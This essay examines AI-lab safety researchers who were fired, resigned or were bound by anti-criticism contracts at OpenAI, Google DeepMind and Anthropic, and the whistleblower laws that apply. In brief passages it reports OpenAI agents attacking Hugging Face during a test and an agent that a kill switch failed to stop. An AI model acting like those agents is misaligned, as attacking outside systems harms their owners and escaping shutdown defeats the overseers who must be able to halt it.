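| Wang | she repeatedly opened an executive's email | she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

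OpenAI's public explanation is more general. In a statement printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company's research leaders say that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. They also mention a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and say that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

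OpenAI may be right. A company can reasonably object to staff discussing its work in disappearing messages, and it has grounds for keeping personnel matters private. But colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what they must avoid. Wang's case is the hardest to understand, because an OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. The three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October. The committee could read the investigation's findings and tell employees, without releasing the details, whether those findings support the company's account.

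OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI accused them of leaking information and that both had worked on its Superalignment team. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that the memo led to his dismissal.

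In all six of these dismissals at Google and OpenAI after Gebru's departure, including Mitchell's, the employer objected to how the employee had handled information. Safety researchers are unusually likely to break such rules because they work with outsiders and collect evidence of problems. A company could therefore apply the rules in good faith and still dismiss critics more often than other employees. To show whether it had singled critics out, one would have to compare their cases with similar breaches by employees who had no quarrel with management.

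*(The number six needs a caution of its own: Greenblatt's exchanges with two of the researchers were part of a single investigation, so the cases are not independent.)*

Signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues is safer than objecting alone, but it has not reliably worked either. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* reports that nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter in March 2026 against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google signed its Pentagon agreement the next month. More disruptive protest has led to dismissals. Lebanon24's *واشنطن بوست* notes that Google fired employees who protested inside its offices in 2024 over its work with Israel.

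### What people said when they left

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and posted his reasons. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes him saying he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time and had "reached a breaking point". He also said his team had been "struggling for compute", a complaint outsiders could check against OpenAI's public promise of computing power for the team. Eleven days after Leike's posts, OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee, which at first could only advise. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

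Chloé Bakalar left OpenAI in late July 2026 without an announcement. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026) says that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that it had no replacement. She worked on ethical approaches to building models, people's relationships with AI systems and the debate about machine consciousness. OpenAI replied that no single owner or team was responsible for AI ethics, since several research teams worked on it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Financial Times* report. Bakalar has given no public reason for leaving, so her departure should not be counted as a protest.

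Two AI researchers raised concerns when they resigned in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote of how hard it was to let values govern actions, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, was more specific. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT, in which users had confided a great deal, and made a prediction that outsiders can check. Tech Brew (2026) reports that she doubted OpenAI would keep its promises to label advertisements and stop them from influencing answers, because advertising would give it a financial reason to break those promises.

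Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who trained new models and was not a safety leader, reached by far the largest audience. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere, but when he resigned on 8 September, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart. People at Anthropic understood them, he wrote, but carried on because they expected nobody else to behave better.

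Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for making superhuman AI safe. Hubinger spoke up from inside the company, and there is no public sign that Anthropic punished him for it. His statement was also easy for the company to tolerate, since its chief executive had been giving similar warnings for years.

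### Robinson's case against fixing things later

David Robinson gave the fullest argument of anyone who left in 2026. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw its safety reports. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he blamed the company's culture more than any particular decision. According to Mint, he described an approach that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

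He mainly criticized *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems in stages and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wanted AI companies to learn from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers add back-up systems so that one failure does not cause a disaster. He also wanted new science to establish whether much more capable models will behave safely when nobody is watching them, before anyone builds them. His examples of what was going wrong were the attack on Hugging Face and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

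OpenAI answered that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. This meets part of the criticism, because a fault that OpenAI catches in training never reaches a customer, and it did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But monitoring still detects misbehaviour after it has begun, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage during a test, without having been released.

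Releasing in stages can expose faults that appear only when millions of people use a product, and it is better to discover them in a weak model than in a strong one. Many aviation rules also came from crashes. So the disagreement is mostly about whether the company will get a chance to repair its mistakes. Suppose each launch carried a 1 per cent chance of a failure that nobody could undo. Over 12 launches, the number Robinson worked on, the chance of at least one such failure would be 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 per cent, however quickly the company repaired everything else. Releasing in stages looks sensible if every failure is repairable, but Robinson thinks that a loss of control over AI would not be repairable.

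The Tom's Hardware article *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that the former employee felt he should have stayed to fight for a change in the company's thinking, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. Ethics staff told interviewers similar things about deadlines and the personal risk of objecting.

### Contracts that forbid criticism

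Employees who resign can inform the public only if they are free to talk. From at least 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their pay. The practice became public because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and then spoke to Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox. He said the equity he put at risk made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

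Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity. Vox then published company documents that included such terms and had his signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their equity and released them from the promise not to criticise, unless that promise was mutual. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up clauses against criticism and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts.

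Google DeepMind had a similar clause in some British contracts. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, says that he objected to it through a formal whistleblowing disclosure in September 2026 and that nothing changed. He resigned in October over Google's military work. On 21 October he published the clause, from an agreement he had signed in 2024. The same day, Sofia Liguori told the BBC that she was in principle barred for life from criticising Google. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, colleagues then checked their own contracts and some found the same wording.

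On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who had left. Four days later a spokesperson said that the company had recently removed the part that applies after employment from new employees' contracts. Google has not changed existing contracts, and NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that staff want it to. They have good reason, because a later executive could decide to enforce the clause as long as it remains in their contracts. Even the new contracts appear to forbid criticism by current employees.

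### What the law protects

British law already voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a *protected disclosure*. The disclosure must be in the public interest and tend to show a listed kind of wrong, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. The rule might protect a DeepMind researcher who revealed that Google had hidden a dangerous fault, but probably not one who objected, as Liguori did, that a lawful military contract was immoral. Kirsch also objected that his clause did not mention the exception, so an employee who read only the contract would not learn of it.

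California's SB 53, a law written for AI companies, passed in September 2025 and took effect the following January. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing or gagging certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell those who use it what is being done about their reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

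SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to certain people, chiefly the state's attorney general, federal authorities and managers with the power to act. Coxon trained models and posted on X, so he would probably fail both conditions. Robinson had the right sort of job but wrote in a magazine. Korbak, Balesni and Wang raised concerns inside OpenAI, which the law can protect, but OpenAI says it fired them for something else. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the permitted recipients, so an employee who speaks to one depends mostly on the company's own rules.

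Other laws fill few of these gaps. New York's legislators removed a whistleblower section from the state's RAISE Act before passing it in 2025, leaving employees with the state's general protections. The European Union's whistleblower directive was due to cover reports of AI Act breaches from August 2026. In the US Congress, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act had not become law when SB 53 took effect.

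### Whether resignations change companies

Within five days of Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei said that he agreed with him "much more than I disagree", as paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, recounts on a personal blog, and published a plan for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Altman endorsed the idea too. It is tempting to conclude that one researcher changed the minds of two chief executives, but the order of events is against it:

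- In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that Amodei and Pachocki signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* that month, and Clubic counts more than 1,200 employees of four companies who called for a collective slowdown.
- In August, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, and METR published its report on the attack.
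- On 8 September, Coxon resigned.

METR's report also influenced Coxon, who called it "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". The same incident therefore contributed to both the resignation and at least some of the executives' concern. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon wrote that warnings like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American laboratories more feasible.

Coxon's resignation probably made the subject harder to avoid. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. By paddo's count, the thread had 28 times as many views as Leike's in 2024. But Coxon had complained that the companies would not stop alone, and the executives were supporting a slowdown that their rivals would join, which harms a company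 much less.

The clauses on criticism are better evidence that leaving can work. Kirsch's internal complaint in September achieved nothing, but Google partly conceded nine days after he and Liguori spoke publicly. OpenAI conceded within a week of the first report about Kokotajlo. In both cases the people who left had a document that reporters could read, and the company was plainly embarrassed and gave up little by conceding. Google may have changed its contracts for new staff before the publicity, but its promise to former staff came afterwards. No resignation described here is known to have stopped a launch or ended a contract.

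Despite these gains, each resignation removes a critic from the company. Suppose nine people advise on a launch, and five of them would delay it. If two of the five resign in protest, the remaining seven favour the launch by four to three. The resignations may still be worthwhile if they persuade one of the four to reconsider or prompt a regulator to intervene, but otherwise they lead to the launch that the two wanted to delay.

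Departures may have left OpenAI with fewer people likely to object the next time staff disagreed with the leadership. Transformer lists four people who appear not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return in November 2023: Leike, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe. All four had left by May 2024. Of ten people named on a Superalignment announcement in December 2023, not counting administrative and communications staff, only three were still at the company. Fortune lists one of those three, Collin Burns, among the people who had left by August 2024.

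Dissenters whose objections are already ignored give up little influence by leaving. Hirschman, writing about officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War and stayed in government, observed that an organisation can turn a dissenter into its official critic, whose objections everyone expects and nobody acts on. But a former employee's knowledge also goes out of date. Robinson could describe how OpenAI prepared its safety reports up to the autumn of 2026, but the public will need somebody still at the company to describe anything later.
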